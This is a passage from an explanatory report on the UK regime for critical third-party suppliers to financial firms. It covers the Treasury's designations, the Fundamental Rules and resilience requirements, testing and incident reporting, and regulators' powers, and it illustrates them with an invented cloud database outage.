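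Bobby Dean, a Liberal Democrat member, was not satisfied. He said AWS and Google Cloud had told the committee on 9 October that they expected to join the regime. He also thought the big cloud companies' market shares made some of the choices "strikingly obvious".

At the hearing, Fairburn agreed with Baldwin that the Treasury could not start the process without a recommendation from the regulators. Meg Hillier, the chair, later said that nothing in the Act prevented the Treasury from doing so. Fairburn replied, "We should check." Hillier was right, and the Treasury had said so in its own guidance in March 2024. Gerace (2025), in *UK finance ministry puzzles lawmakers over workings of critical third parties law*, reported the accusation that the minister and her officials had misstated how their own legislation worked.

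The Treasury could designate a critical third party without a recommendation from the regulators, so it chose to wait for them. Overlooking this affects the argument over who was responsible for the delay, because the Treasury could have blamed the regulators for a slow start if it had needed their recommendation.

Fairburn reasonably defended that choice on the grounds that the regulators supervise financial firms and know better than the Treasury which services are critical. Rigby added that the authorities already monitored operational incidents and had coordinated their response to the AWS outage. But she accepted that Parliament had created the regime because "something more is needed".

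In its January 2026 report on AI, the committee said that it was "not clear to us" why the Treasury had been so slow, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). The Treasury replied in April that it was still gathering evidence on potential designations and promised its first decisions by the end of the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Hillier told Computer Weekly that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable" and that she could not understand why it was taking so long.

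The Treasury kept its promises. The July designations came about four months before the date Rigby had accepted at the hearing, and more than five months before the end of the year. What happened in 2025 is less clear. If the Treasury kept to its usual six-month timetable, the formal process began in early January 2026, a full year after the rules took effect, and most of the delay came before it began. The process may instead have started earlier and overrun. Rigby told MPs in November 2025 that there had already been "good engagement with a number of companies", which fits either explanation.

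The government's reasons explain its caution better than its delay. Identifying the right legal entities and systemic services takes work, and an error could have imposed costs on the wrong company. But the Financial Policy Committee had been monitoring cloud providers since 2018, and at least two of the obvious candidates were expecting the decision.

It is harder to show that the delay did any damage. Designation would have let the regulators demand information from AWS directly, which might have helped them understand its outage sooner. But it would not have fixed the fault that caused the outage, and there is no public evidence that a lack of information made the disruption worse.

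### The second group

On 17 November 2026 the Treasury designated five more companies, which Wraight calls the second cohort of a rolling programme. His report does not list the systemic services that the regulators will oversee, so the table shows each company's main business with financial firms.

| Designated company | What it mainly supplies to financial firms |
|---|---|
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Aladdin, software for managing investments and measuring their risks |
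| Bloomberg L.P. | Market data, news and trading tools, including the Bloomberg Terminal |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Software and network connections for making payments |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Systems for processing trades after buyers and sellers have agreed them, and for communicating with shareholders |
| Form3 UK Limited | A platform that processes payments for banks and connects them to payment systems |

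The first four companies sell general-purpose computing to almost every industry. Most of the second group sell specialised products to finance, and some are far smaller than Amazon or Microsoft. Form3 must have many fewer customers than any of the cloud providers, so the Treasury presumably gave a lot of weight to what banks use it for. This fits the wording of the test, which covers the type of customer and the importance of the service as well as the number of customers.

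Form3's designation also suggests that a supplier cannot avoid being designated by preparing well for outages. Its chief legal officer, Giles Hawkins, pointed out that the company runs its services on several cloud providers at once to keep payments moving. This should make a long outage less likely, but the test concerns the damage an outage could do.

BlackRock is a different case because it is best known as an asset manager, and parts of the group are regulated financial firms. The regulators' exclusions apply to services, so supervision of BlackRock's funds would not necessarily exempt Aladdin, the software it sells to other investors. Charlotte Keenan, BlackRock's head of government affairs for the region, said the company had provided this kind of technology to financial institutions for more than 20 years. If Aladdin failed, many investment managers, including some BlackRock competitors,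 could all have trouble seeing their risks or placing trades at once.

In November the Treasury also designated two American entities directly, BlackRock Financial Management and Bloomberg L.P. In July it had chosen British or other European companies within the four cloud groups, though Rigby had told MPs that it could designate suppliers in any country. Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, said that "a coherent global approach will be key", perhaps because the company would prefer not to answer similar questions from several countries' regulators.

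The two groups were only four months apart. On the usual six-month timetable, the Treasury would have started considering the second group by about May, before it announced the first. It now seems able to work on several suppliers at once, so another eighteen-month gap is less likely.

The Treasury still expects the number of critical third parties to be small, although it noted in July that the law sets no limit. Some suppliers with a record of widespread disruption, such as ION, EquiLend and CrowdStrike, are not among the nine. The Treasury does not announce which suppliers it is considering or has decided to leave out, so their absence does not show that they failed the test.

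## What the providers must do to keep services running

A critical third party must follow two layers of rules. Six Fundamental Rules set general standards of conduct, and eight Operational Risk and Resilience Requirements cover what the company must have in place to keep its systemic third party services running. Each of the three regulators issued its own version of the rules, but the duties are identical. Both layers fit on about three pages in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2024).

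Most of the detail is in the Bank of England's joint supervisory statement, which uses "must" for a binding duty and "should" for the way the regulators expect a company to meet it. A company may achieve the same result another way.

The regulators received 62 responses to their draft rules and summarised them in the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024). Technology suppliers wanted to keep costs down by relying on the certificates, tests and procedures they already had. Financial firms wanted suppliers to be more accountable and to share more information. The summary usually gives the number of respondents who held a view but not whether they were suppliers or financial firms, so it is hard to tell what suppliers argued about particular rules. The financial firms' arguments are clearer because two trade bodies published their responses. UK Finance (2024) represents around 300 firms, and AFME's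 *Consultation Response CP26/23* (2024) gives the views of banks in wholesale markets.

Most respondents supported the regime's aims. One saw no evidence that suppliers needed to become more resilient, and doubted that the regulators were competent to oversee them. The regulators concluded from the suppliers' responses that some suppliers did not understand how an outage could threaten the financial system.

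### The six Fundamental Rules

A critical third party must:

1. conduct its business with integrity
2. conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence
3. act in a prudent manner
4. have effective risk strategies and risk management systems
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively
6. be open and cooperative with each regulator, and disclose anything about itself that the regulator would reasonably expect to know

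The regulators based these rules on similar ones for banks and insurers. Rules 1 to 5 apply only to systemic third party services, but rule 6 applies to every service a company provides to financial firms. If rule 6 were narrower, the regulators might not hear about a minor product that was quickly becoming important.

In the draft, all six rules applied to all services for financial firms. Twenty-three respondents supported this and ten opposed it, arguing that only systemic services could threaten the financial system. UK Finance and AFME accepted the wider scope. Three of the supporters warned that providers might struggle to manage risk in two ways. The regulators still sided with the ten opponents, because a provider may sell hundreds of services to finance. They promised to keep the decision under review. The practical effect may be small, since a company is unlikely to have separate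 standards of integrity for different products.

Rule 3 requires critical third parties to act prudently. For a bank, that includes holding enough capital to absorb losses and enough liquid assets to pay what it owes. Critical third parties have no capital or liquidity requirements, and one respondent argued that the rule made little sense without them. The regulators kept it and explained that a provider should have enough money, staff and technology to support its systemic services in normal times and in a crisis. It should also be able to show that it is financially viable. For a listed company, published accounts may be enough.

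Under rule 6, a provider should tell the regulators if it plans to retire a systemic service, replace an essential supplier or move a backup site to another country. It should also warn them about any problem that is likely to become a serious incident soon. Eight respondents wanted a similar duty of openness towards customers, and UK Finance proposed a rule requiring providers to help financial firms meet their own regulatory obligations. The regulators thought their information-sharing rules already covered this, but they told providers to adopt "transparency by default".

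### Governance, risk, technology and change

The eight requirements apply only to systemic services. UK Finance supported this limit, pointing out that a large cloud provider may offer more than 200 services. But a provider should treat anything that could reasonably affect a systemic service as covered, including internal systems that customers never see.

To see how the requirements would work, suppose that 20 banks keep their account balances in a cloud provider's managed database, and that the regulators consider the service systemic. The provider runs the machines, installs updates and makes backups, while the banks decide what to store and who can see it.

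The governance requirement (1) is meant to ensure that warnings reach people who can act on them. The provider must give staff essential to the database clear roles and a clear way to report problems to their superiors. It must also appoint at least one person with enough authority and knowledge to deal with the regulators. If the database failed at 3am in London, the regulators should be able to reach that person and, through them, the engineers working on the fault.

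The draft rules specified a single contact, but three respondents thought this might be impractical, so the final rules allow a team. UK Finance and AFME worried that providers would choose someone too junior. Two other respondents wanted the regulators to hold individual executives accountable, as they can at banks. The regulators could not do this because the relevant part of the Financial Services and Markets Act does not cover critical third parties.

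A foreign company does not have to set up a UK subsidiary or branch, because the rules apply to its services for UK financial firms wherever it runs them. It needs only a UK address where the regulators can send legal documents. The draft rules would have required a company without a UK establishment to nominate a legal person in the UK, but the regulators replaced this with the simpler address requirement.

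Under the risk management requirement (2), the provider must identify, monitor and manage threats to the database, such as a dishonest administrator, a fire or a power shortage. It must also update its methods after incidents.

Technology and cyber resilience (4) has its own requirement because attacks can spread quickly and without anyone noticing. The provider should watch for unusual activity in close to real time, fix weaknesses promptly, and plan its recovery on the assumption that its defences have already failed. The draft required providers to ensure that their technology was resilient, but the final version requires only "reasonable steps". This is fairer, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never fail, but it also makes it easier for a provider to argue after an outage that it did enough.

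One respondent wanted to delete this requirement, or to let providers meet it with certificates under international standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security. This fits the suppliers' general argument against duplicate checks, which is that a global provider already pays auditors to check its systems, so another inspection may cost money without making them safer. The regulators accept certificates only as partial evidence, because an auditor may confirm that a provider has a recovery plan without finding out whether the plan would work.

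The change management requirement (5) covers faulty updates and badly planned upgrades. Before changing the database, the provider must assess the risks, test the change and approve it. It should also plan what to do if the change goes wrong, such as returning to the previous version. The regulators drew on the CrowdStrike outage, which happened while they were finishing the rules, although this requirement does not bind CrowdStrike.

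### The supply chain

A provider that runs its own systems well can still fail because of another company. The supply chain requirement (3) therefore covers the companies that directly or indirectly help it deliver a systemic service. Those essential to delivering the service are called Key Nth party providers. For the database, the owner of a rented data centre might be one, but an office furniture supplier would not.

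The provider must manage risks from anywhere in this supply chain. It has extra duties for Key Nth party providers and for companies in its own group that are part of the chain. It must take reasonable steps to ensure that they know about its obligations, help it meet those obligations and give the regulators relevant information. It should also investigate a key supplier before signing a contract and check on the supplier at least once a year afterwards.

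The draft imposed the more demanding duties on a wider set of suppliers. Four respondents called parts of the draft disproportionate, and some suggested limiting the duties to key suppliers. The argument for this limit is strong from a provider's point of view, because a provider may buy from a very large number of companies, most of which could fail without stopping the database.

Financial firms, meanwhile, often have no contract with their provider's suppliers and so have little power to make them answer questions. AFME called transparency about subcontractors a long-standing "pain point", and four respondents singled out the requirement as particularly useful. The regulators tried to satisfy both sides by narrowing the extra duties while keeping the general duty to manage supply chain risks. They also broadened the definition of a Key Nth party provider beyond companies that supply services,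 so a company that makes essential equipment could now count.

Two respondents worried about disclosing trade secrets and other sensitive information. The Bank of England agreed that providers could protect such information, but did not accept confidentiality as a blanket excuse for withholding it from the regulators. It is less clear what happens if a key supplier refuses to cooperate. The provider can influence the supplier mainly through their contract, which the provider should update at the first suitable renewal after designation. A small customer of a powerful chip maker might not get the terms it wants.

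### Mapping the database

Mapping (6) requires a provider to identify, within 12 months of designation, the people, sites, software, suppliers and other resources behind each systemic service, and to document how they depend on one another. The first four companies have until July 2027. After that, they should update their maps at least once a year and whenever something essential changes.

The requirement is meant to make providers identify vital dependencies before they fail. A map for the invented database might include the following.

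| Type of resource | What the map records | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| People | The engineers who can restore the database | Only two of them know the full procedure |
| Sites | Two data centres in London and a backup site in Ireland | The London sites share a power connection |
| Data | The location of every copy of the banks' records | An administrator could delete all the copies from one account |
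| Software | The database program and its open-source components | The main and backup systems would share any flaw |
| Supporting services | The systems that direct traffic and check logins | The backup site depends on a login system in London |
| Key Nth party providers | The owner of one data centre | The same company owns the backup site |

How the listed parts depend on each other matters as much as the list itself. Starting from the database, the provider would ask what each part needs to work, and then what those things need. It might find that the login system keeps its records in the same database. If both failed, engineers could be unable to log in to repair either.

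A provider should focus its mapping on resources that are essential to the service, in enough detail to find weak points and design useful tests. It does not have to map every cable and employee. If two services use the same resources, one map can cover both.

The trade bodies UK Finance and AFME thought the draft was unclear about internal systems. They pointed out that major cloud outages had begun in services such as the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into internet addresses, and in systems that check users' identities. The regulators responded by stating explicitly that providers must map services such as DNS. They did not adopt the trade bodies' term, "internal essential services", to avoid adding jargon.

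The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 supported the trade bodies' argument, because the failure of an internal address system brought down other services. A good map should show such dependencies, but it probably would not have revealed the unlucky timing that caused the original fault.

One respondent wanted providers to be free to choose their own mapping methods and to use other tools as well, and the regulators agreed. Another wanted more specific instructions because long supply chains are difficult to map, but the regulators feared that this would force very different companies into the same approach. But if each company describes its suppliers differently, the regulators may find it harder to notice that several critical third parties depend on the same supplier.

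### How much disruption is too much

Under the incident management requirement (7), a provider must limit an incident's effect on the financial system, cooperate with the regulators and affected firms, and keep a written plan, or "playbook", for serious incidents. It must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service. Without such a limit, a provider might design its recovery around what is technically convenient instead of how quickly the financial system needs the service back.

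The limit is the point at which failing to restore the service would pose an unacceptable risk to the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The provider chooses it, but the Bank of England and the other regulators expect it to include at least one measure of time and to work for busy periods as well as normal ones. The provider should start by assuming that the service has failed, and not spend much effort on the cause or likelihood of the failure.

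Suppose that the banks using the database have to finish critical payments by 6pm, and that after an outage they need three hours to check their balances and clear the queue of payments. The provider then has to restore the database by 3pm. A four-hour limit on outages would protect the day's payments only if the outage began by 11am. The provider might choose a two-hour limit instead, although faster recovery would probably cost more, and even that would not cover a failure after 1pm.

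The provider could set a limit on lost data as well as on downtime. If the database handles 1,000 transactions a second and loses the last five seconds of data, the banks must reconstruct 5,000 transactions. The provider should also consider whether its backup site could cope with a payday, when demand might be several times higher than usual.

The October 2025 outage shows why the provider has to consider the whole service. The DynamoDB database was back within three hours, inside a four-hour limit, but a bank that needed new virtual servers could have had trouble until that night. If the regulators treated the database and servers as one systemic service, a four-hour limit would have reflected the disruption to customers more realistically.

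Providers must test whether they can stay within the limit and tell their customers what it is. The Prudential Regulation Authority's rules do not explicitly require them to stay within it during a real incident. A provider that exceeded the limit would not automatically have broken the rules, but it might have done so in another way, for example by managing the incident badly.

The consultation changed this part of the rules considerably. Banks and other financial firms set impact tolerances, which are limits on disruption to their important services, such as payments. In the draft, regulators expected a provider to take these into account and, as far as possible, choose a compatible limit. That seems logical, since a bank that can tolerate three hours of disruption may have a problem if its provider allows four.

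Several respondents said that the expectation might be impossible to meet. Different banks set different tolerances for similar services, and a provider may not know which bank services depend on its database. UK Finance and AFME said that their members did not want to give suppliers this information, because it was confidential and would take work to prepare. The regulators dropped the expectation.

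Instead, providers should encourage customers to say which services matter most and how quickly they would need them back. Customers can compare the provider's limit with their own tolerances. If the database has a four-hour limit, a bank with a three-hour tolerance can negotiate a shorter limit in its contract or find another way to keep payments going. This is more practical than the draft, but it leaves more of the work to the bank, which may have little bargaining power.

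UK Finance had suggested that the regulators instead give the provider anonymous information about the lowest relevant tolerance. This would have addressed much of the concern about confidentiality, and the provider would not have had to guess what its customers needed. The regulators did not adopt the idea, and the Bank of England's summary gives no reason.

One respondent wanted to remove the limit. It argued that providers learn little by testing a service beyond the point where they expect it to fail, and should concentrate on the service levels promised in their contracts. The regulators disagreed because a contract reflects what two companies have agreed, and the failure of a shared database could harm many others. They also noted that ISO 22301, a recognised standard for business continuity, already uses a similar concept.

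### When a service ends

Besides outages, services can stop because a provider restructures, loses a court case, comes under sanctions or goes out of business. The termination requirement (8) is meant to prevent customers from losing their data or having no time to move.

The provider must have arrangements for ending a systemic service in an orderly way and, where relevant, transferring it to someone else. It must also let financial firms recover their data and other assets in an easily accessible format. It should share its plans with customers so that they can prepare their own, and should help them for a reasonable period after the service ends.

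In the invented example, the provider might shut down the database and offer a newer one. It should tell the regulators in advance, give the 20 banks time to move, and return their records in a form that other software can read. The banks would still need to adapt their own applications and check that the new system worked. This would be harder if the applications relied on features that no other database has.

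Financial firms wanted to make it easier to leave a provider. UK Finance said that providers should not use commercial or technical obstacles to discourage customers from moving. The regulators agreed that providers should not create "undue barriers". UK Finance also wanted any other critical third party taking over the service to be required to cooperate, but the final requirement does not include this. AFME supported plans for orderly termination but warned that there might be no alternative service to move to, so termination should be a last resort.

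One respondent feared that a provider might have to hand over its proprietary technology along with the data. The regulators replied that providers would not have to transfer or license their intellectual property beyond what an orderly exit required. Another respondent pointed out that a provider cannot decrypt data if only the customer has the keys. In that case, the provider can return the encrypted data, and the customer has to decrypt it.

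The termination requirement continues to apply if a provider becomes insolvent, including in foreign insolvency proceedings, but the court-appointed insolvency practitioner can ask the regulators to waive or change it. The regulators therefore expect a provider to make its arrangements while it is financially healthy. If it waited until it ran out of money, it might be unable to pay the engineers it needed to move customers' data.

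Two respondents wanted a rule making critical third parties prepare for resolution, the process authorities use to manage a bank's failure while protecting its essential services. The regulators said there was a limit to what they could require, because the UK has no equivalent process for critical third parties. Four respondents wanted a rule requiring adequate financial resources, but the regulators thought the requirements on risk management and termination were enough.

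Providers must plan for insolvency, but they do not have to set aside money to keep the service running while customers leave. This may be reasonable for the largest cloud companies, which are unlikely to run out of money suddenly, but it is riskier with smaller, specialised suppliers.

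## How the providers are tested and report incidents

A critical third party must be able to show the regulators that it can comply with their rules. It must assess itself in writing, test its systemic third party services against hypothetical disasters, rehearse its incident plans with customers and report serious incidents as they happen. The provider produces nearly all of this evidence itself, so the regulators must judge how far to trust that evidence.

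### Self-assessments

A provider must send the regulators an interim self-assessment within three months of designation and an annual self-assessment after that. Both cover the topics listed in the regulators' joint supervisory statement, *Operational resilience* (Bank of England, 2024).

The provider explains how it meets each of the eight resilience requirements. It might describe the checks it made on the owner of a rented data centre, the security tests it ran over the past year, or how it would help a bank stop using its services. It should also say what it has learned from tests and incidents, give totals for near misses, and name any scenario in which it could not keep a service within its maximum tolerable level of disruption. It can leave out the supporting audit reports and test results, but should hand them over if the regulators ask. The regulators want factual language and warn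 providers against an excessive "good news culture".

Five respondents to the consultation on the draft rules doubted that a provider could finish its first self-assessment in three months. Two suggested six months and two others suggested twelve. According to the Bank of England's summary, the regulators agreed that the deadline would be challenging but kept it because they want to know early where a provider is weak. They accept that this interim self-assessment may be less polished and may not show full compliance. It will almost certainly have gaps, since a provider has a year to finish its maps, playbook and first tests.

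The regulators read each provider's self-assessment alongside test results, incident data and what they learn in meetings. Their joint document on oversight states that "self-assessment does not mean self-regulation" (Bank of England, 2024). Once a year they hold an internal meeting, the Annual Review, to agree on the main risks at each provider and plan the next 12 months. They then write to the provider and expect the senior people responsible for its systemic services to reply with a plan.

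Even an honest self-assessment can be uninformative, because a provider can't report a weakness it hasn't noticed and may obscure a known one with general statements about its processes. One respondent doubted that self-assessment would push providers to improve, and recommended regular independent reviews. The regulators decided not to require these, arguing that they can order an outside review of a particular provider when they see a reason. Ordering reviews only as needed costs less than requiring them regularly, but it relies on someone suspecting a problem first.

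### Scenario tests

A scenario test should show whether a provider could keep a systemic service within its maximum tolerable level of disruption during a severe but plausible event. The regulators expect tests at least once a year, and sooner if a serious new threat appears. The provider assumes that something has already failed and looks at how it would recover. Its scenarios should regularly include events such as the loss of a key supplier, a ransomware attack, a power failure, staff absences or a botched update.

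"Plausible" means consistent with past events, although a provider may extrapolate from them to reflect known trends. The most severe scenarios may put the provider's own survival in doubt. The regulators also suggest running one scenario several times and making it harder each time.

The invented cloud provider's database holds account balances for 20 banks and has a four-hour limit on outages. The provider wants to test whether it can move the database to its backup site in Ireland. The move might take an hour on a quiet Sunday if the engineers are warned in advance. It might take six hours at lunchtime on a payday if the London login system is also down and one of the two engineers who know the procedure is on holiday.

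The provider chooses its own scenarios, so it could pick ones it expects to pass. Success in every test may therefore reflect easy tests rather than a very resilient service. To make it harder to set easy tests, the regulators expect the provider to tell them and its financial customers in advance what it plans to test. The regulators can ask for other scenarios, and they look particularly closely at how a provider chose its scenarios and how severe it made them.

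The rules also largely let the provider choose the type of test. A provider will learn more from actually moving a database to another site than from discussing the move, but a live test could itself cause an outage.

The provider must share the results with the financial firms that use its systemic services, along with anything it did in response.

### Exercises with customers

A provider's incident management playbook sets out who judges how serious an incident is, who takes charge, how often customers and the regulators get updates, and how the provider corrects false rumours. It should also name at least one group through which the provider will work with the whole financial sector during an incident, such as the Sector Response Framework, run by the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group. One respondent thought that sending incident reports was enough cooperation. The regulators disagreed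 and pointed out that working through a group would also spare the provider from answering the same question from many firms.

In a playbook exercise, the provider acts out a simulated incident with a representative sample of its financial customers. They consider whether its information and support are good enough and arrive in time, then suggest improvements. The provider must send the regulators a report as soon as practicable, and should tell them within six months what it has changed. The regulators may watch an exercise and invite foreign authorities to watch too.

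One respondent argued that providers should test their plans internally and just share information with customers. The regulators replied that internal tests do not give a provider feedback from the firms that an incident would affect. For example, a provider might plan to post updates on a page that banks can reach only by logging in. Its own staff might never notice the problem, but a bank would if the incident also stopped it from logging in.

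The draft rules required an exercise every year. The final rules require one within 12 months of designation and then at least one every two years, partly to make it easier for financial firms to take part. Three respondents wanted participation to be compulsory, and one of them said that voluntary attendance would not give a view of the whole system. The regulators have kept participation voluntary for now, though they think taking part is in firms' own interest.

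The volunteers may not be typical, because large banks have specialist resilience teams to send, while a small payments company that relies more heavily on the provider's messages may have nobody to spare. An exercise can also be too easy. Three respondents favoured tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an incident, because providers could hold them more often and include more firms. The regulators allow these but expect providers to hold more intensive ones too.

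### Deadlines for the first four providers

The rules have applied to the first four companies since 13 July 2026, when they were designated, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The transitional arrangements in the supervisory statement set the following calendar for them.

| Date | What the four companies have to do |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2026 | Start complying with the rules, including incident reporting |
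| 13 October 2026 | Submit their interim self-assessments |
| 13 July 2027 | Finish their maps and playbooks, and hold their first scenario tests and playbook exercises |
| 13 October 2027 | Submit their first annual self-assessments |
| July 2029 at the latest | Hold their second playbook exercises |

The October 2027 date assumes that the year runs from the interim deadline, because the Prudential Regulation Authority's rules say only "annually thereafter".

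The deadline of 13 October 2026 has passed, but there appears to be no public confirmation that the four companies met it. This does not suggest that any of them missed it, because nobody has to publish a self-assessment and even customers have no right to see the interim version. In November the regulators asked for views on how to recover the cost of oversight and requested data on providers' income from systemic services, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

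The five providers in the second group are about four months behind the first four. All nine should therefore hold their first playbook exercises by about November 2027. A large bank could be invited to several exercises within a year, which may make it harder for each provider to recruit a representative sample.

### What counts as a reportable incident

The FCA acknowledged in July 2026 that the regime "can't and won't end all disruptions". When a disruption happens, the provider must decide whether its effect on a systemic service, or on financial firms' data and other assets, is serious enough to count as a CTP operational incident. A series of linked events can count as one incident.

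The draft definition of an incident included events that could cause disruption but had not done so. Six respondents objected that this would produce too many reports, because many faults could cause an outage but never do. The regulators narrowed the definition to events that have affected a service or the provider's operations. Providers cover near misses in their self-assessments instead.

The definition is deliberately broader for data. If intruders get into a provider's systems, the provider may not know whose files they copied, or whether the customers had encrypted them. The provider must still report the intrusion if it may have seriously harmed firms' data. The damage may also come much later, because attackers can steal encrypted data and keep it until they can read it.

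Four respondents complained that "serious" was open to interpretation. The regulators replied that any disruption beyond the maximum tolerable level counts as serious. A provider that waited until then would report far too late. If the limit were four hours, for example, customers would have no report for four hours. The provider should therefore also consider how its own staff have classified the incident and whether it needs urgent action, such as from senior management. A provider could still play down an incident in the first hour, when the information would be most useful.

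A provider must also notify the regulators immediately of certain other events, such as a lawsuit, an investigation or financial trouble, if they could seriously affect its systemic services or its ability to follow the rules.

### Initial, intermediate and final reports

The provider must report to both the regulators and the affected financial firms. One respondent objected to direct reports to the regulators, because providers may not know how an incident has affected each customer. The respondent added that neither an equivalent American rule nor DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, required direct reports. The regulators kept the requirement because it would be "self-defeating" to oversee providers without a way to hear from them promptly.

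The initial report is due as soon as practicable after the incident. It describes what happened, when the provider detected it, which services and countries it affects, what the provider is doing and how long recovery should take. It also gives customers a contact. The regulators also receive the names of the affected firms and any other authorities the provider has told, plus anything else that would help them judge the risk to the financial system.

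Respondents were divided over whether to set a fixed deadline for reporting incidents, and the regulators decided against one because incidents vary so much. They told providers to put speed before detail. They also dropped a proposal that the report should include suspected causes, after some respondents pointed out that a wrong guess could lead banks to take the wrong action.

The provider must send an intermediate report after each significant change, such as finding the cause, exceeding the maximum tolerable level of disruption or restoring the service. The final report covers the root causes, the planned repairs and when the provider expects to finish them, how likely the incident is to happen again, and lessons for the provider and its customers. The regulators normally expect the final report within 30 working days of the end of the incident, but a provider can take longer if it needs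 to.

This timetable may already have applied to the Google Cloud outage of 20 October 2026. If the outage counted as a CTP operational incident and ended that day, the regulators would normally have expected a final report by 1 December. Outsiders cannot tell whether it counted, because the list of systemic services is not public.

### An invented outage, hour by hour

Suppose a faulty update stops the invented database on Tuesday 14 September 2027. The banks still have a 6pm deadline for critical payments and need three hours to catch up once the database recovers. The report times are also invented, except that the final report arrives on the last day the regulators would normally expect it.

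| Time | What the provider knows and does | What the regulators learn | What one affected bank learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10am | Alarms show that the database has stopped | Nothing | Its payments are failing, perhaps because of its own systems |
| 10.15am | Engineers see that all 20 banks have lost the service, and managers start using the playbook | Nothing, unless a bank calls | Its own systems are working |
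| 10.40am | Sends the initial reports, with the cause still unknown | A database used by 20 named banks has failed and should recover by 1pm | The provider is at fault and expects to recover by 1pm |
| Noon | Finds the faulty update and sends intermediate reports | The cause, and a new estimate of 2.30pm | The cause, and the new estimate |
| 2pm | Reports that the outage has passed the four-hour limit | The provider has exceeded its limit | The provider has exceeded its limit |
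| 2.30pm | Restores the database and reports the time | The database is working | It can start checking its balances |
| 5.30pm | Continues to investigate | The banks have made their critical payments | It has cleared the queue with half an hour to spare |
| 26 October | Sends the final reports | The root causes, the planned repairs and the chance of a repeat | The same, with general advice for all 20 banks |

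At 10.40am the regulators learn who else has lost the service, which the provider does not have to tell the bank. They can see whether the 20 affected customers include several of the country's largest payment banks, and may activate the Authorities' Response Framework to coordinate with the Treasury. The bank may not know that the same fault is holding up a payment it is waiting for.

The regulators still do not know which banks have stopped making payments. The provider may not know either, because it can't always see how each bank uses the database. The respondent who opposed direct reporting was right about this, but this limitation is a reason to collect reports from both the provider and the banks. Financial firms will have their own incident reporting rules from 18 March 2027, according to HSF Kramer.

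The first estimate could do harm if it is wrong. A bank that expects the database back by 1pm might decide not to start processing urgent payments by hand, and would lose more than an hour before learning of the error. Providers must take reasonable steps to check what they report, but a quick report will sometimes contain a bad estimate.

### What customers can see

Financial firms that use a systemic service are entitled to know the provider's maximum tolerable level of disruption and to see the results of its tests and exercises and its annual self-assessment. The provider must also give them any other information they need to manage the risks of using the service, and should share urgent information as soon as practicable. It can share all this information through a secure website. The rules do not give the same rights to the public or to a bank that is only considering becoming a customer.

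The draft rules required providers to share only a summary of each annual self-assessment. Four respondents wanted the full document, with sensitive parts removed, because a summary might be too vague about matters such as testing. Two others opposed sharing even a summary. One said it could create security risks and might lead providers to tell the regulators less. The regulators decided to require the full document but allowed providers to redact confidential or sensitive information.

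The provider decides what to redact, and may be tempted to remove facts that are embarrassing but not dangerous. A customer would see only that something was missing, but the regulators have the complete version and could notice what was removed. They have told providers that redactions should not undermine the duty to give customers enough information.

Customers also do not receive the playbook. Several respondents asked for it, but the regulators thought it might contain confidential information irrelevant to customers. Firms that take part in an exercise will see some of it in use.

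The providers' case for relying on what they already have is strongest on paperwork. Three respondents warned that a separate playbook for finance would be disproportionate and would increase operational risk. Staff could plausibly lose time during an outage working out which plan to follow. The regulators dropped the idea. They also let providers reuse incident reports written for other authorities, if these contain the required information, and promised an optional reporting template.

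The case is weaker for certificates, because a bank can't learn from them how long its payments would stop if the London data centres lost power. Customers have good reason to ask for more, since they remain responsible for their own services and cannot inspect most of the provider's systems. But detailed descriptions of weak points would also help attackers, and they are more likely to leak if more firms receive them.

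The regulators' compromise seems reasonable, and some providers may find it easy to follow. The lawyer Angus McFadyen said in Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* that a good number of critical third parties already give customers live dashboards, while others will have to do more. A dashboard shows whether a service is working now, but not how it would cope with a disaster. The test results due by July 2027 will give customers their first detailed account of that, and the providers' first annual self-assessments will probably follow that October.

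## What the regulators can do to a provider

If tests or incident reports reveal a weakness that a provider fails to fix, the regulators can investigate it, order it to act, criticise it publicly or restrict its business with UK financial firms, but they cannot fine it. Each of the three regulators holds all of these powers, which are in sections 312M to 312R of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*.

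### Powers that do not require a breach

Section 312M lets each regulator make rules for critical third parties. Section 312N lets a regulator address a problem at a single provider by giving it a direction, which is a written order to do something or stop doing it. The regulator can do this even if the provider hasn't broken any rule. In the invented example, the regulators could direct the provider to make its backup site in Ireland independent of the London login system, or to postpone a risky update until after payday.

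The regulator must give reasons for a direction and let the provider object. By default, a direction takes effect only once the provider can no longer challenge it. The regulator can make it take effect earlier, or immediately, if it reasonably considers this necessary.

A provider might hesitate to obey a direction that could harm some of its customers, such as one to disconnect a hacked service that a bank still needs. The Act protects the provider and its staff from damages claims for following a direction whose purpose is to reduce a threat to the financial system, unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights law.

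The regulators can also demand any information they reasonably need for their oversight. According to the Bank of England's joint document on oversight, regular requests may cover service availability, audit reports and papers from internal committees. If something worries them, the regulators can do a "deep dive" into one part of a provider's work, sometimes on site, or compare several providers on the same topic. They may use formal powers early, "and not merely as a last resort".

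Section 312P also allows the regulators to commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert. They can choose the expert themselves or make the provider appoint one, but the report is for the regulators in both cases. The expert might diagnose a risk, check a repair or test something the provider has told the regulators. If the invented provider said it could move its database to Ireland in an hour, an expert could examine the records of past tests and watch a new one. Commissioning a report does not imply that the provider has done anything wrong.

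### Investigations and sanctions

When a regulator suspects a breach, it can appoint investigators, who can demand documents, compel people to answer questions, and enter premises with a warrant. The Bank of England's enforcement policy, which also covers the PRA, lists factors the regulators consider before punishing a provider. These include the seriousness of the breach, how quickly the provider reported it, and the provider's past record. The regulators also consider the shared responsibility model, which is the contractual division of security and configuration duties between a cloud provider and its customer. A provider may have a good defence if a bank left its own files open to the internet. The FCA has a separate policy with the same substance.

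The Act lets the regulators publicly censure a provider and impose several kinds of ban or condition. These could affect the invented database and its 20 banks as follows.

| Sanction | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Public censure | The regulators publish a statement that the provider failed to test its backups |
| Ban on new business | The provider cannot sign up a 21st bank |
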